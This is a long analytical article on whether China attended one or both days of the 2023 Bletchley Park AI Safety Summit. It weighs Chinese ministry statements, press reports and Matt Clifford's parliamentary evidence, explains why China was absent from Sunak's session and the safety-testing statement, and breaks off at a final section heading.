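# Did China attend only part of the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit?

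## The summit, its programme and China's invitation

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting on the risks of the most advanced artificial intelligence. The British government hosted it at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north-west of London, on Wednesday 1 and Thursday 2 November 2023. According to China's science ministry and the British organiser Matt Clifford, China's delegate, Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui, attended on both days, although China is commonly said to have come only for the first. The ministry's statement appears in Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* (2023), and Clifford's evidence to MPs appears in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). On the second day China joined a closed meeting of ministers, but not the smaller meeting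 that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired at the same time.

People who repeat the short version tend to confuse three questions: whether China attended a given meeting, whether Britain had invited it to that meeting, and whether it agreed to the resulting document. The answers differ, and Britain had partly settled them weeks before the delegates arrived at Bletchley.

### Why Britain called the summit

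Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, the day he met President Joe Biden at the White House. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited a warning dozens of experts had made a week earlier that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics and nuclear weapons do. Sunak argued that no country could make the technology safe alone, but he did not say which countries would come. Officials promised "key countries" and referred to "likeminded allies". They mentioned China only when ranking Britain's AI industry third behind the American and Chinese ones, which left it unclear whether China would be invited.

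Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave, were Sunak's two representatives for the summit. Clifford later explained the hurry to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. Spending more had so far produced more capable models, but even the developers could not predict what a new one would do. By default, almost anybody would be able to use it, including people who meant harm.

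The UK government called such systems frontier AI, which the introduction page of its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance defined as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The benchmark therefore changes as the technology advances, and in November 2023 it was GPT-4 and its nearest rivals. Officials wanted the summit to concentrate on misuse, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control, where an advanced system no longer acts in line with human values and intentions. They thought other international bodies were better placed to deal with bias, misinformation and job losses, although one of the summit's roundtables did discuss harms of that sort.

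They also wanted a small event, with around 100 participants, so that the discussion would stay focused. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), about 150 people came, including ministers, company executives, academics and campaigners.

### The programme and the invitation

On 16 October 2023, sixteen days before the summit opened, the UK government published a programme for both days, also under the heading *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Most of it covers the first day, which was for guests of every kind. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, would open a plenary session, and countries at the forefront of AI development would then comment. Delegates would then split into roundtables. Four would cover risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of using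 frontier AI throughout society. Another four would cover what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do, with one roundtable for each group. A panel on AI in education would close the day.

The government said that on the second day Sunak would convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts" to discuss what steps to take on the risks of emerging AI. "In parallel", Donelan would reconvene her international counterparts to agree next steps.

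So the split into two simultaneous meetings was public more than two weeks before Wu spoke, and it cannot have been Britain's reaction to anything the Chinese delegation said or did on the first day. The programme lists no countries under either meeting. A journalist who read it closely in October could have worked out that some governments would miss Sunak's meeting, but not that China would be one of them.

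A day later the government put its reasons for inviting China in writing. Some British politicians disliked the idea, and on 19 September an MP had asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology what assessment it had made of how inviting China might affect national security. The department replied on 17 October, in UK Parliament's *China* (2023), that Britain's general policy towards China was to protect British institutions and infrastructure, align with partners, and engage with Beijing where that served the national interest. It argued that the risks of frontier AI, including misuse for biological or cyber attacks, inherently cross borders, and that Britain could not protect its own public from them if it excluded "one of the leading nations in AI tech". It had therefore decided that inviting China was in the national interest.

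The department gave the MP a thin reply to the question about the security risk, making the case for China's attendance without saying how large it thought the risk was or how it had weighed it. The reply is more useful as evidence of what Britain had offered. The department wrote that it would invite China "to the Summit" and did not mention a limit to one day or session. The Chinese delegation may still have been excluded from some meetings, since the programme from the day before already included a small separate one. But it would have been odd to describe an invitation for Wednesday alone in those words.

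### Wu Zhaohui on the first day

On the eve of the summit, the UK government updated its list of confirmed attendees, another page of its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance. The list includes China among 27 governments other than Britain's. It also includes four Chinese organisations: the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, and Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety in China and sent its chief executive, Brian Tse. Baidu, whose Ernie Bot was then China's best-known counterpart to ChatGPT, is not listed. Because the list does not separate attendees by day, it cannot show who was in which room on the Thursday, though it is good evidence of whom Britain expected at the summit.

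Wu spoke at the opening plenary on the Wednesday. Photographs show Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the US Secretary of Commerce, on the stage listening to him. Two weeks earlier, on 17 October, Raimondo's department had tightened its restrictions on the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Donelan told CNBC that China's decision to come was a "massive" gesture, and she compared AI to climate change, where countries acting separately would not get the result they wanted (NBC DFW, *China says it will back global consensus on AI*, 2023, republished from CNBC).

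English translations of Wu's speech vary slightly between reports, but the substance is the same. He said that China was willing to "enhance dialogue and communication in AI safety with all sides" and would contribute to an international mechanism for governing AI, with broad participation and consensus. He also promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of China's positions that President Xi Jinping had announced in Beijing on 18 October. Citing it, Wu called for tighter management of technological risks, for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have a larger say, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, put more stress on balance, reporting in *China calls for global cooperation at AI safety summit* (2023) that the delegation urged all countries to give equal importance to development and security.

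There was also some friction in the speech. Wu said that countries have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size and scale", according to BusinessCloud, a technology news site. Bill Drexel, of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, read a similar line as an allusion to the American chip restrictions, according to *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023). Drexel also noticed that Wu defended the open release of AI models, which lets others run and adapt them. China benefits from that practice, while some people in the West had begun to worry that it would put dangerous capabilities in the wrong hands. Drexel may well be right about the chips, but Xi's initiative, announced two weeks earlier, already included the claim to equal rights, so Wu was repeating settled Chinese policy rather than writing a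 retort for the summit.

According to Xinhua, the Chinese delegation took part in the discussions on AI safety and planned to hold bilateral talks with other countries. Clifford told MPs that China was "fully included" in the first day. The chair's summary, which the UK government published at the end of the summit, also suggests that China took part. It lists China's initiative among the international efforts that participants mentioned, and China's domestic AI rules among the national frameworks that they presented to one another. All sides agree that China took part on the Wednesday, but they disagree about the Thursday.

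### The Bletchley Declaration

The countries attending agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, the document most people associate with the summit, on the first day, 1 November. The text was settled before the summit opened, as Gale and Xing (2023) reported for China Daily in *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway*. China's agreement to it therefore does not depend on anything that happened on the second day.

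The UK government published the declaration's full text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The countries begin with the benefits they hope AI will bring to health, education, food security, science and clean energy, and with familiar concerns such as privacy, fairness and bias. They then define frontier AI much as the British government had, but add narrower systems that could cause comparable harm. They name deliberate misuse and failures of control as sources of substantial risk, and say they are especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They write that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

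The countries resolve to take modest steps. Their agenda is to identify the safety risks they share, build a scientific understanding of them, and develop policies in each country according to the level of risk. They will collaborate "as appropriate", while recognising that approaches may differ with national circumstances and laws. They also promise to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

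In the Declaration, the countries say that developers of unusually powerful AI systems have a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including through testing and evaluation, and they include testing tools in their agenda. But no government commits to testing a particular model, and no company commits to handing one over. Those matters were covered in a separate safety-testing statement on the second day, which does not list China. A reader who confuses the two documents could wrongly conclude that China refused the Declaration or that it accepted government testing of new models.

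The Declaration is not binding. When the MP Dawn Butler asked Clifford whether it was, he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it was a communiqué, "not a treaty", and created no formal obligations beyond being a public statement. Newspapers wrote that countries had "signed" it, and Clifford also used the word, but the published text ends with a list of the countries represented and has no signatures, so "agreed to" is the safer description.

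Press reports also disagree about the number of countries. The list has 29 names, 28 countries and the European Union, and most of the confusion is about how to count the EU. The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI*, referred to 28 countries "including the US, EU and China", as if the EU were one of the 28. Gale and Xing had 27 countries and the EU, probably because they subtracted the EU from that total. Henshall counted 29 countries, which is right only if the EU is a country. The summary above Reuters' first-day story, *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023), gave the number as "more than 25". All of these versions include China.

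The attendee list also comes to 28 countries once Britain is added, but they are not the same 28 as in the Declaration. New Zealand is on the attendee list but did not agree to the Declaration in 2023, while Chile is in the Declaration but not on the list. New Zealand joined the Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, as its technology minister, Judith Collins, announced in the New Zealand Government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*.

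## Present or absent on the second day: the accounts compared

Well before the summit opened, newspapers were predicting that China would miss part of it. In September 2023 the Guardian reported that Britain might bar Chinese officials from half of the event, and later press reports said that Britain would not invite China to the second day. A reporter who did not see Wu at Bletchley on the Thursday could therefore have assumed that China had not been invited that day.

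Some previews loosely suggested that China would be present on the second day. In *We owe it to our children to grip AI risks ‘early enough’* (2023), published late on the Wednesday evening, the British radio station LBC wrote that Sunak would arrive the next day to host representatives of 27 countries, along with technology companies and civil society groups. That description fits the whole summit better than Sunak's own meeting, for which the government had promised only a small group. In *China takes safety initiative at AI summit in England*, Xing (2023) wrote for China Daily that Wu had led a delegation to the two-day summit, held on Wednesday and Thursday. But Xing was giving the dates of the event, and China Daily last updated the article on the Wednesday, so it cannot show what Wu did the next day.

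Prime Minister Sunak led one session on the second day while Donelan led a parallel session for ministers. Most of the contradictions in the coverage come from treating the two as one meeting.

### What reporters could see on 2 November

On Thursday, Sunak greeted his guests in front of the cameras and posed with them for a group photograph. Wu took part in neither the official handshakes nor the photograph, and according to Reuters he did not feature in any public event that day. The British government described the people meeting Sunak as "like-minded senior representatives from governments around the world". They included US Vice President Kamala Harris and the president of the European Commission. Britain did not list China among them and declined to say why.

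Wu's absence from the Thursday photograph is good evidence that he was not one of Sunak's guests, but little evidence about whether he was elsewhere at Bletchley. Donelan had stood in the middle of another "family photo" with international ministers on the Wednesday, according to a caption in Table.Media's *AI Safety Summit: China also wants to collaborate on rules for AI* (2023). Wu was also junior to the others who appeared on the Thursday, and Reuters suggested that diplomatic protocol might have played a part.

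At the closing news conference, a journalist asked Sunak why Britain had excluded China from the final day. Sunak did not answer directly, but said he had achieved the outcome he wanted, with China engaged in the process, and that those who opposed inviting China and those who thought it would never agree to anything had both been wrong. He neither accepted nor denied that China had been missing all day. He could have cleared the matter up by mentioning Donelan's meeting, but he did not. Perhaps he did not want to draw attention to a Chinese vice minister whose invitation some MPs had criticised, or perhaps he preferred to talk about the agreement.

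In his prepared statement, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that "the whole international community" had agreed that day to the State of the Science report, a planned expert report on frontier AI, and that every country had committed to nominate experts. On the testing of new AI models, he credited only "like-minded governments and AI companies". His wording implies that a larger and a smaller group of governments had each agreed to something on the Thursday, and that China belonged to the larger one. This does not prove that Wu was in a room at Bletchley, since a government can agree in writing or in advance, but it would be a strange thing to say if China had dropped out of the summit that day.

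Kinnard (2023), writing for the Associated Press news agency in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, reported that China "did not attend the second day" and that the day had focused on meetings among a small group of countries with shared values. Kinnard then listed a roundtable that Sunak held with politicians from the EU, the United Nations, Italy, Germany, France and Australia. All of this describes the Prime Minister's session. Kinnard gave no source for China's absence and did not mention the ministers' session, so she most likely mistook the guest list of one meeting for that of the whole day. The copy of the story on Quartz, a business news site, still had the sentence in 2026, which helps explain why people still repeat it.

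### The Chinese ministry's reply

The first public sign that China had attended the second day came on Friday 3 November, when its science ministry told Reuters that Wu had been present on the Thursday. Reuters wrote that nobody had previously reported China's part in the second-day ministerial meeting. When Reuters asked why Wu had not featured in the public events, the ministry told it to "contact the British sponsoring government department" about the meeting's arrangements and outcomes. A British government spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries' participation.

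The Chinese ministry said that its delegate had been present on the second day and referred questions to Britain, the host. The British spokesperson refused to discuss any country's participation, which neither confirms the Chinese claim nor casts doubt on it. The ministry's answer carries some weight because it was specific, it came within a day, and dozens of people from other governments could have contradicted it.

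The ministry made a narrower claim than many readers took from the Reuters story. Reuters said in its opening sentence that China attended "a top-level ministerial meeting", but it did not quote the ministry as saying that Wu had sat down with Sunak. Reuters does not seem to have realised that there were two meetings. It referred to "the second day's senior meeting" and "Thursday's meeting", which it said Sunak had chaired, as if there had been only one. That would mean Wu had been in the room with Sunak and Harris and the British had kept quiet about it, so the story considered why Britain might not have wanted to advertise the Chinese presence. A simpler explanation is that Wu attended Donelan's parallel meeting, which the British government had put in the programme on 16 October.

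Kontan, an Indonesian business newspaper, ran the story under a headline saying that China took part in the "Leaders' AI Meeting", although the text does not use the word "leaders" in that sense. The Japan Times ran the same opening paragraphs, with "ministerial" in both places where they describe the meeting that China joined.

Chinese media add little on this point. CGTN's *Chinese vice science minister leads delegation to AI Summit in UK* (2023) includes a photograph of Wu speaking on the Wednesday and was last updated at 16:21 on 2 November. If that is Beijing time, as is likely for a Chinese state broadcaster, it was 8:21 a.m. in Britain, too early to report on the Thursday's meetings. The Chinese news site Huanqiu's *首个全球性AI声明* ("The first global AI statement") repeated Xinhua's report of planned bilateral talks but gave no day for them. The Chinese account of the Thursday therefore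 comes from the ministry's reply to Reuters.

### Admitted on both days, or seated with the leaders

Journalists who wrote that China had partial access came closer to what happened. The Guardian, which had raised the possibility of a ban in September, reported that Chinese officials were allowed in on both days but that Britain did not invite them to the more sensitive talks. Later in November, Horsfall wrote in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, published in the South China Morning Post, that Chinese officials attended both days but were not invited to "a public meeting on the safety and security risks ...". Few people were invited to that meeting, so by "public" he may have meant that its participants were on show, unlike those at Donelan's meeting. Both accounts distinguish attending the summit from being invited to every meeting, which the Associated Press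 report did not do.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published the piece that went furthest in the other direction the week after the summit. In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, Hall and Ray (2023) called it notable that Wu had been at "the closed-door government leaders' meetings" on the second day, and added that nobody had publicly acknowledged this at the time. Wendy Hall, a professor of computer science at the University of Southampton, and Trisha Ray, who works on technology policy at the Atlantic Council, are well informed, but they gave no source. Their wording, including the point about the missing acknowledgement, is close to the headline on the Reuters story, and they may well have relied on it. Or they may have meant "leaders" loosely, for anyone who leads a delegation, in which case they were correctly describing the ministers' session. Either way,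 the piece is not independent evidence that Wu met Sunak's group.

### Clifford's evidence to MPs

Clifford gave the fullest account on 8 November, six days after the summit, when he appeared before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Aaron Bell, a committee member, said he thought inviting China had been sensible but was confused by the reporting. He said people had assumed that China was not at the Thursday meetings. China had then said that its minister was there, but it had not signed up to the testing of AI models. Bell asked whether Clifford could explain the disagreement.

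Clifford answered that there had been none. He said the organisers had decided early on to make the first day "broad and inclusive". They had "then realised" how much material there was, and added a ministerial track on the second day, chaired by Donelan, to continue the discussions among countries only. He said China "was involved in that, and participated fully", and had signed up to the session's main product, the State of the Science report. The organisers had also always planned a separate session on the second day for like-minded countries, by which the British government meant partners with shared values and security ties. He said China was left out of that session for reasons to do with the companies and testing involved.

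Bell asked Clifford to confirm that China had not taken part in the public events on the Thursday but had said that its minister was present. "That is right," Clifford replied. His answer confirmed the Chinese ministry's claim, after the British government's spokesperson had withheld confirmation five days earlier.

Bell then asked whether there had been a separate discussion about testing. Clifford said there had been "two tracks on Thursday". Sunak had chaired one about security co-operation, with like-minded countries only, and Donelan had chaired the other, about the State of the Science report. Britain had invited ministers from all 28 countries to Donelan's track, and "China did participate". Clifford insisted that the plan had not changed, because there was always going to be one track for the G7 and some other partners and another, broader one.

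These answers do not fit together perfectly. If the organisers only "then realised" that they needed a ministerial track, they had not at first planned one for the second day. Yet Clifford also said that there were always going to be two tracks. He was answering MPs without notes of the sequence, and he may have meant that the plan was settled by the time Britain sent out the invitations. But his first answer, if he had the order right, would explain the September forecasts. For a while the second day may have consisted only of a meeting that Britain never meant China to join. Somebody who heard about the plans then could accurately have told a newspaper that China faced a ban from half of the summit, although that was out of date by 16 October at the latest.

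### How far to trust him

Clifford had an obvious interest in the answer. He had helped to organise the summit, his job was to end that Friday, and he had just told the same MPs that bringing China to the table was "a huge step forward for international governance of AI". Reports that China had walked out, or that Britain had sent it home, would have undermined that achievement. His claim that China participated "fully" should be treated with caution, because nobody outside the room can check it and the word might also have described a delegate who sat silently through the meeting.

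It is much more certain that Wu was there. The Chinese ministry had already said so before Clifford gave evidence. Neither source was disinterested, and China had its own reason to say Wu attended, since no government likes to look snubbed. But Clifford was speaking to a parliamentary committee about a meeting to which Britain had invited 27 other governments, so a false answer would have been easy to expose. Emran Mian, a senior official in Donelan's department, was giving evidence beside him and did not correct these answers. The claim that China was absent all day comes from reporters who were not in the ministers' session and cited nobody who was.

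Official papers support Clifford's outline but do not confirm the detail. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) includes summaries of three second-day roundtables, published on 3 November, the day the government's spokesperson declined to discuss attendance. Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, chaired a discussion of priorities for the five years to 2028. Donelan chaired a practical discussion of next steps, which covered the risks of AI models and the use of disinformation and deepfakes in elections. She and James Cleverly, the Foreign Secretary, chaired the third, on where AI offered the greatest opportunities, including in healthcare and developing countries.

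Donelan's discussion of next steps closely matches what Clifford described. According to its summary, the State of the Science report was "an important first step" and countries should nominate people to its advisory panel. The summary also records that "some ministers" were worried about deepfakes in coming elections. It does not give their names or countries, and neither do the other two summaries, so these papers don't show whether Wu spoke, or whether he joined one roundtable or several. Clifford's "two tracks" also look like a simplification. The two roundtables that Donelan chaired or co-chaired fit easily into the track he said she led, but Dowden's could belong to either track or to neither.

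On 9 November, the day after Clifford's evidence, Donelan's department gave Parliament a written account of the summit, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The department wrote that all the countries attending had welcomed the State of the Science report, but did not mention China or explain that the second day had been divided. It attributed the plan for safety testing to "countries and leading AI companies", without listing the countries. A reader relying on this statement alone could have supposed that all 28 governments, including China, had agreed to the testing plan.

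In January 2024 the MP Andrew Western asked for the names of the people who had represented governments and organisations at the summit. The UK government replied on 24 January by pointing him to the list it had published before the summit, and said a more detailed one would follow "in due course", once it had dealt with data protection rules.

### Three common sentences

China attended both days of the summit. The Chinese ministry and the British organiser both placed Wu there on Thursday, the second day, and no participant is on record as saying otherwise. But China appeared in public only on the first day, and most journalists could not tell whether it attended the second because they could not enter the closed meetings.

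Britain invited China to the ministers' session on the second day but not to the Prime Minister's session, which ran at the same time. By Clifford's account, Britain never intended to invite China to the Prime Minister's session. It is therefore false that China was excluded from the whole second day. "Excluded" could apply only to the Prime Minister's session, and whether it is fair even there depends on why Britain drew up the guest list as it did. People following from outside could easily take that session for the whole day because it had the famous guests, the photograph and the news conference.

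The claim that "China attended the leaders' meeting" rests on a loose headline. The governments involved use the phrase for a specific session, not for any gathering of senior people. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which ten countries and the EU adopted at the next summit, refers to the safety-testing statement of 2 November as an outcome of the "Bletchley Leaders' Session". This was the Prime Minister's session, which Clifford said was for like-minded countries only. China did not adopt the Seoul text. The ministry in Beijing is not on record as saying that Wu sat at a table with Sunak and Harris, though it would have had good reason to mention it if he had.

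## Not invited or not willing: why China was not in the Prime Minister's session

On 2 November the Philippine news site Rappler published a news-agency report that said in one sentence that China was not present that day and "did not put its name to the agreement on testing". The report gave no evidence that China had been invited and declined, or that anybody had asked it to agree to the text, though readers could easily conclude from the sentence that China had stayed away because it objected to the agreement.

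No British or Chinese official has said on the record that China turned down an invitation to the Prime Minister's session. Two senior British ministers said in advance that China would not join everything.

### What ministers said beforehand

The government first described the summit as a meeting for "like-minded countries" only, according to the Financial Times. Oliver Dowden and James Cleverly defended Britain's later decision to invite China in a September interview with the newspaper during the UN General Assembly in New York. Dowden argued that there could be no "meaningful multilateralism" without engaging with China, but said Britain was still "working through" exactly how China would take part. Asian Lite's *AI a danger for multilateralism, says Dowden* (2023) carried the same remarks on 25 September. Hughes (2023) reported for the Press Association that month, in *China invited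 to Rishi Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row*, that Sunak's representatives were talking to China and other countries about the "precise nature of their participation".

Jeremy Hunt, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, was blunter. He told Politico that Britain was "not going to invite China to every single part" of the summit, so he was describing a British decision rather than Chinese reluctance.

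On 26 October, Dowden told BBC radio that China had accepted its invitation but that one had to "wait and see who actually turns up", according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*. So Britain allowed that China might stay away. On the first day of the summit, with the Chinese delegation already at Bletchley, he told Bloomberg TV that like-minded countries would be working together in some sessions and "it might not be appropriate for China to join", Reuters reported. Sunak did not announce the agreement on testing until the following day, so Dowden cannot have been making an excuse for a Chinese refusal at Sunak's Thursday meeting.

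So Britain had planned a limited role for China. Britain's reasons are harder to establish, because "not appropriate" could cover almost any motive. The two agreements that governments reached on the Thursday are better evidence of those reasons.

### The safety-testing statement

*Safety Testing* (2023), published by the UK government, contains the full text of the safety-testing statement from the Prime Minister's session. The statement lists the governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain, and the European Union. It also lists the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

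Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the second day had "a separate invite list" of nine developers, which matches the statement if Google and its subsidiary DeepMind count as one. Seven of them had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The organisers added Elon Musk's xAI and the young French company Mistral, which Clifford considered important to include because of its interest in open-source models. The statement does not name Alibaba or Tencent, which Britain had expected at the summit.

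The participants agreed that new frontier models needed rigorous testing for dangerous capabilities before and after release. Developers would design and run safety tests and find technical ways to reduce the risks. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders also evaluated models developed in their countries, under their own laws, especially for risks to national security, public safety and society. They planned to invest in public testing capability, work towards shared methods and standards, and share results, where safe, with other countries where a model would be deployed. Britain's contribution was its new AI Safety Institute, which was to have its evaluation process ready in time for the models expected in 2024.

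These commitments are looser than the publicity suggested. Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed in the statement to provide access to their models for testing before release, but the word "access" does not appear in it. Sunak welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had, but that access seems to have rested on separate arrangements. Three leading laboratories had promised access that summer, and Clifford said the detailed contracts were still being negotiated. He conceded that the statement was not binding and that, in theory, the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow".

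The participants wanted to extend their cooperation to more countries, and especially to help developing ones build the capacity to test models. But each government would work on evaluations with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", a description the United States would find hard to apply to China.

### The State of the Science report

The governments' other agreement on the Thursday was much less demanding. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), they would support an international review of research on what frontier AI could do and what risks it posed. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would chair it, with support from a group of academics and advice from a panel of representatives from the attending countries. The reviewers would summarise existing work and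 identify gaps, without producing new material or recommending policies. Clifford expected governments to nominate mainly academics from outside government, which he said would let all the countries take part equally.

A government could support such a report without revealing secrets or letting anyone inspect its companies' models. China's support is therefore good evidence that it was willing to cooperate on the science, but weak evidence of what it would have done about the testing plan.

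China is one of 29 countries that, along with the EU, supported the report. The Bletchley Declaration has one fewer country because it does not include Mexico. Nineteen of the 29 are missing from the safety-testing statement, including India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland and Ukraine. Three of the nineteen (Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain) belong to the EU, which took part. Reuters and Rappler remarked only on China's absence from the statement, and neither suggested that India or Switzerland had refused to back testing.

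In his closing speech, Sunak credited the report to the whole international community but the testing plan only to like-minded governments and companies. He called the report's expert panel "truly global" and presented the testing agreement as building on the work of the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, neither of which included China. He mentioned China by name only in connection with the Declaration.

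The UK government's web pages were less precise. The introduction to the safety-testing statement said that "the countries and industry leaders represented at Bletchley Park" had agreed to collaborate on testing. Officials used almost the same phrase for the countries supporting the State of the Science report, which included China. The press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* attributed the testing plan to "countries and companies developing frontier AI", which could also describe China. The full text of the statement shows that China did not back the plan, but someone who read only these summaries might think it had.

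### The explanations on offer

Some of the British opposition to China's presence came from fear of spying. Sunak faced a backlash in his own party that September after news emerged that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for Beijing. Hughes reported that the researcher insisted he was completely innocent. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to reconsider the invitation.

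Ministers had security in mind. Dowden told the Financial Times that he was "totally clear about the national security implications of China". Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, stressed that the summit was about safety, not advancing the technology, which "we would not want to share with anybody but our allies", according to City AM's *UK minister*. These remarks are good evidence that ministers were generally cautious about sensitive technology. But no minister is on record as connecting the arrest with the guest list for Sunak's meeting, and any claim that the case affected the list is a guess.

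Pressure from allies is a more plausible reason. Japan, the United States and the EU resisted China's involvement, according to Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, an online summary of a Politico report. Britain was reportedly considering a role for China in policy discussions but not at the centre of the diplomatic events, which is close to what happened. After holding a workshop for experts, the research group GovAI had already warned in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* that inviting China might reduce other governments' enthusiasm and make some subjects harder to discuss freely.

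A separate meeting for like-minded countries would have addressed both concerns, and Japan, the United States and the EU all attended it. It would also have fitted the policy of aligning with partners set out in the October written answer from the UK Parliament. But the claim about allied resistance rests on press reports of private diplomacy. No official confirmed that an ally had asked Britain to keep China out of that meeting.

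Wu's junior rank, which Reuters raised to explain his absence from the public events, is a much weaker explanation. On 16 October Britain had announced a separate meeting for a small group, and ten days later Dowden was still saying he would wait to see who turned up. Hunt and Dowden both spoke of limits on China, not on junior ministers, so a more senior Chinese delegate would probably not have got into Sunak's meeting either. Protocol might explain why Wu was not in the photograph, but that is also speculation.

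Reuters also mentioned speculation that Britain wanted to present a united front, without saying who had suggested it. The idea is reasonable, since a host that gathers like-minded countries to announce an agreement with companies presumably wants them to look united. But it does not explain why Britain thought China would make the group look less united, and no British official gave it as a reason.

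The last explanation, that China refused to back testing, shaped the coverage most. Reuters wrote that the Chinese science ministry "declined to say why China did not agree to the proposal". That wording implies that someone had put the proposal to China, but there is no evidence that anyone did. The ministry's silence is consistent with a refusal, but equally consistent with Beijing not wanting to admit that nobody had asked.

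In his plenary speech the day before, Wu had also called for a system to test and assess AI by level of risk, as RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) reported. China was therefore not against testing in principle. But Wu could have meant that Chinese regulators should test Chinese models, so it doesn't follow that Beijing would have joined a scheme run by Western governments with American companies.

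### Clifford's answer

Clifford told Aaron Bell that there had been no disagreement with China over testing and called the matter "more a jurisdictional issue". Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China, he said, and no Western AI company served customers inside it. The meeting was for countries with "aligned values and long-standing security co-operation", which wanted to agree on "quite intrusive safety testing" with the companies operating in their jurisdictions. The organisers had judged early on that it would never be appropriate to have that conversation with China.

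The safety-testing statement gives some support to the point about markets. Each government was to oversee the testing of models developed in its own country and share the results with countries where companies would deploy them. If Western companies did not offer their models in China, there would have been no results to share with Beijing, and British testers would have had little reason to ask for Alibaba's models.

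But separate markets cannot explain the rest of the guest list. Neither India nor Brazil is in the statement, although Western AI companies had plenty of users in both. Governments also didn't need a leading AI developer of their own to take part. Australia, Italy and Singapore did, even though every company in the statement is American except Mistral and the London-based DeepMind. The governments in the statement have more in common in their political alignment and security ties with Britain, which were the other half of Clifford's answer.

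The point about markets also applies only to the meeting with companies, which was the second of two that Sunak was due to host that day. According to a preview in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, he would first discuss international priorities for the next five years with a small group of governments and the UN, then meet the companies to discuss testing. China could have discussed those priorities regardless of where its companies sold their products. Britain kept the first meeting small and like-minded too, so it must have had a broader reason than jurisdiction. Political alignment and security ties are the best-documented reason for China's absence, because Dowden had pointed to like-minded countries before the meeting and Clifford gave the same explanation in more detail afterwards.

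"No disagreement" is accurate in a narrow sense, since Britain had not invited China to the meeting and China could not reject a text there. Clifford did not say that China would have agreed. When Bell asked what China had said about testing AI models, Clifford replied that he was not an expert and would not speculate about what Beijing would do. He said China's existing AI rules were "much more stringent" than anything in the West, partly because a state without free speech has to control what its models produce. He hoped that Chinese and Western standards might converge, but thought China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime, because the two sides had "non-aligned systems" and did not cooperate broadly on security. The organisers had assumed this when they drew up the guest list, so they did not find out what China would have said.

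## What China's participation was taken to mean

British ministers called China's presence at Bletchley a success, while critics in their own party thought China's promises were worthless. Before the summit, a Chinese newspaper had complained of second-class treatment. Analysts disagreed over whether the summit had changed anything, and several made predictions, some of which can be checked against later summits.

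### The ministers' claims

In a speech on 26 October 2023, Sunak defended inviting China, arguing that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" unless Britain at least tried to engage all the leading AI powers. He admitted he was not completely certain that China would come. At the closing news conference a week later, he said both groups of doubters "were wrong."

He had refuted only the people who predicted that China would never agree to a text. China's agreement could not disprove the other group's judgement about the drawbacks of inviting it, because a government can agree to a text it intends to ignore.

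Donelan went further in the House of Commons on 9 November. Parallel Parliament's copy of the debate, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), records her telling MPs that sceptics had said China would not come, then would not sign, and then would not agree to go on collaborating "in the long term". She said China had done all three. The summit had ended only a week earlier, so on the last point she could only have meant that China had promised to collaborate. She also said that Britain could not have a substantive conversation about AI without the leading AI nations, and that China was second in the world.

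She did not mention her best evidence, which was China's part in her own meeting on the Thursday. None of the twelve MPs who questioned her after the statement asked about China's second day or objected to the invitation. Only Greg Clark, who chaired the committee that had heard from Clifford the day before, mentioned China. He congratulated her on getting the United States, the EU and China to agree a communiqué.

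### Would China keep its word?

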